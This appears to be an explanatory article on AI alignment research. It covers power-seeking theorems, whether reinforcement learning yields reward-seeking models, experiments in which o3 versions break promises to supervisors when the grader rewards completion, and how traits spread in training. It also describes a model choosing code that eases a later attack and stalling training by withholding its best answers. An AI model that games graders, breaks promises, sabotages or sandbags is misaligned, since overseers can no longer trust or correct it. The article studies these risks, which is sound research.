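An influential warning about power-seeking AI comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which studies agents that follow an optimal policy in a Markov decision process. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between outcomes B and C. The three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. A is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, so an optimal agent shuts down in those two and stays on in the other four.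 If staying on gave access to nine outcomes instead of two, staying on would be optimal in nine tenths of the orders.

The paper defines power, roughly, as the value an agent could achieve from a state under optimal play, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that shuts down has only one outcome and averages ½, while an agent that can choose the better of two outcomes averages ⅔. The theorems extend this to environments where one action leaves open a copy of every option that another action does, plus additional options. For most reward functions, in a precise sense of "most", optimal agents prefer the action that keeps more options open.

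Nobody has shown that training a language model produces an optimal policy, so the theorem does not directly apply to language models. Computational hardness is not the main reason it doesn't apply, since linear programming can find an optimal policy in any decision process small enough to write down.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. Suppose the agent in the example picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 2. Averaged over the six orders, it ends up at A only a third of the time. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome shuts down in only two of the six orders. Rearranging the rewards changes what these agents choose, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. An agent that tosses a coin between shutting down and staying on is not retargetable, and has no tendency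 to stay on.

This version of the warning therefore holds even if training never finds an optimum. Applying it to language models requires showing that changing the reward would redirect training towards many different outcomes. That is doubtful for behaviour the starting model almost never shows, because training with sampled answers cannot reinforce an answer that never comes up. Both theorems also count possible reward functions, but developers do not choose theirs at random and may, for example, choose rewards that favour shutting down on request.

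### Whether trained models pursue reward

Turner also disputed the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* points out that the reward in policy gradient training only determines how strongly an update reinforces what the model just did. The model does not need to observe the reward or have any concept of it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, gives an example that comes from Turner's essay. A cleaning robot may learn a computation that makes it grab whatever looks like trash in the middle of its view. The reward strengthened this computation, but the robot need not be trying to get reward.

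Turner adds that an agent that has never taken control of its own reward has never had that behaviour reinforced. An agent that was optimal in every possible situation would take control wherever doing so increased its reward. But optimality in every situation is a much stronger assumption than a local optimum on the training tasks, which may never include an opportunity to take control.

Critics replied that some systems do aim at reward. The game-playing program MuZero plans by searching for moves with high predicted reward. Others, including Cotra in 2022 and Carlsmith in 2023, described how ordinary training could produce a model that aims at reward. Tracking what earns reward is useful on many tasks, so training may reinforce it even though nothing in the algorithm requires it. This reply is compatible with Turner's point about the mechanism, and whether training produces such a model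 is an empirical question.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A well-known boat-racing agent that spins in circles to collect points hacks its reward but doesn't seek it, because it has no concept of reward. A model seeks reward without hacking it if it would like to fake passing a test but refrains because it expects the grader to notice.

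### Measuring reward-seeking

Whenever the grader rewards the behaviour that developers intend, a model that wants to please the grader behaves like one that wants to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about the grader.

They fine-tuned two copies of the same model, each on about 20 million tokens of invented articles, memos and manuals. One copy's documents said that a grader rewards one coding style while users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The gap between the copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not imitate an example.

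The two parties' preferences had to be opposed because, in preliminary tests, documents about a single party led models to infer that the others wanted the same thing. With opposed preferences, the method was tested on short programming tasks and correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions tended to follow the grader more, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

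In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could complete its task only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set it was the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
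|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 samples. For the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below what it was before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general, which is a reason to look at the gap rather than the individual rates.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary open-weight models with versions that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. The average gap for gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 to 86 points on one coding feature. The gap for Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

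None of these results needs an optimum. The o3 versions come from the middle of a training run, and the evidence is a trend across them. The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and cannot rule out that some difference between the documents favoured one party.

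A large gap also doesn't show whether a model follows the grader because it values approval for its own sake or because approval helps it protect some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motives plausible.

### How traits spread during training

Whether reward-seeking or any other trait becomes more common depends on what each training step reinforces. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an exact formula. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, such as 1 if the answer is flattering and 0 if not. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the answer's probability. The average level T of the trait then changes by

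ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where the covariance is over the model's answers before the step. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. (A second term appears if the score of a given answer also changes, as it can when s measures something inside the model.)

Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are correct and flattering, 10 per cent correct and blunt, 20 per cent wrong and flattering, and 30 per cent wrong and blunt. A training step multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.1 and of every wrong one by 0.9. Flattering answers then rise from 60 to 62 per cent, although the reward depends only on correctness. This increase of 0.02 equals the covariance between an answer's multiplier and whether the answer is flattering.

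The formula holds for a single step from any starting point. With exact gradients, the weights stop changing at a local reward optimum, so ω is 1 for every answer and the covariance is zero. A trait can therefore spread this way only while the model has not reached a local optimum.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered arithmetic questions with four answer options, and each prompt included a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion on the test questions. The formula closely tracked this change.

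Copying a suggestion that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for guessing. A model that could solve every problem would earn 1 and would gain nothing by copying a wrong suggestion. The habit of copying therefore came from training that had not reached the best possible reward.

The same approach gives predictions for larger runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviours change during reinforcement learning from how common they are beforehand and how much the reward favours them. Applied to the reward R itself, its rule is

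dR/dt = κησ

where σ is the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt, and κη is a constant of the training recipe. Once the spread is gone, the reward stops rising, whether or not better answers exist. With the constant fitted on a single run, the predicted gains across 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also emphasises the starting point and describes a rich-get-richer effect like the softmax gradient's.

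Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The variety of training tasks may also matter. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety lets it dominate even if it starts very rare. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread over 100 environments. A habit that helps in only one environment gets about ten useful updates, while a strategy that helps everywhere may get all 1,000.

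Like the formula by Soubki and colleagues, these predictions concern the direction and speed of change and don't require training to reach an optimum, so a proof that local reward optima are hard to find would not weaken them. The predictions also don't show that every model will become a reward-seeker. A narrow habit may start out so much more common than reward-seeking that it still dominates, and the Olmo result shows that the balance can differ between runs.

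### What a local reward optimum would certify

If a model is at a local optimum of the reward, no small change to its weights would both remove a bad habit and raise the reward. To rely on this guarantee, developers would have to reach such a point, verify that they had reached it, and know that the reward measures what they want.

Training may not reach an optimum. A softmax policy may have no optimum at any finite weights, and large training runs usually stop when their budget runs out. A local optimum may also be useless, as in the network that ignores its inputs because its neurons are silent.

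Verification can only be approximate. Exact tests can be intractable at kinks, and elsewhere the expected reward must still be estimated by averaging over samples. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the check can detect only gains above 0.001. Then it cannot detect bad behaviour on inputs that make up less than 0.1 per cent of training, however harmful the behaviour would be. It also cannot detect bad behaviour on inputs that never occur in training.

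Optimising a flawed reward for too long can make a model's answers worse. A model that exploits a mistake in the reward model may be at a local optimum of the reward, so certifying that it is at an optimum would not show that it does what developers want.

Even an accurate reward can fail to determine how an agent behaves. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that, during training, was always at the right end of the level. Running right and looking for the coin earned the same reward, so training did not favour either. The agent learned to run right, which fails when the coin is somewhere else.

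A reward-seeking model and an aligned one may differ in the same way. If the reward-seeker correctly predicts what the grader will reward, both earn full reward, and further training on the same tasks creates no pressure to remove the reward-seeking. Varied tasks may not help if the grader is accurate on all of them.

Tasks with many correct answers give a model still more freedom. AISI worries that a misaligned model could choose, among equally correct programs, one that makes a later attack easier. One proposed defence is to make the model choose randomly among good solutions, so that it cannot use the choice for a hidden purpose. This defence adds a requirement to the reward, because optimising the original reward more thoroughly would still leave the model free to choose.

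It is less clear how far training runs with the same starting point diverge in practice. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order. The resulting models ranged from one that claimed human feelings to one that produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words. But each model assigned its own rewards, so these were not different optima of one fixed reward. The experiment shows only that small random differences can grow large when so little constrains training.

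### Whether the worst case matters

An obvious objection to this inquiry is that hardness theorems concern the worst case. Language models aren't trained on data sets that encode Local Max-Cut, and real training runs lower the loss despite these theorems. The usual reply is that a safety guarantee has to cover unfavourable cases too. *Learning Theory* makes this point about attackers, who can look for the rare inputs on which a model is unsafe, so good average behaviour offers little assurance.

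The two sides often mean different things by "worst case". An attacker searches over inputs to a finished model for one that makes it fail. PLS-hardness concerns a search over weights, and its worst case is a training problem that makes this search hard. The difficulty of training a model to an optimum therefore doesn't determine whether the model will fail on a rare input.

For the training problem, the objection is mostly right. A developer needs only evidence about one particular run, not an algorithm that reaches a local optimum on every data set, and a hardness theorem does not rule out that this run has converged. The theorem would matter for a guarantee of efficient convergence on all data sets, which would be false unless every PLS problem can be solved efficiently.

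The objection is weaker if an attacker or a model can influence the training problem. An attacker may plant data, an opposing model in a debate changes the rewards, and a model that withholds answers affects its own training data. In these cases the developer can't assume that the problem is typical. But building a PLS-hard instance would require exponentially fine detail, and an adversary has much easier options. For example, a model can stall training by never showing its best answer, even when the optimisation problem is trivial.
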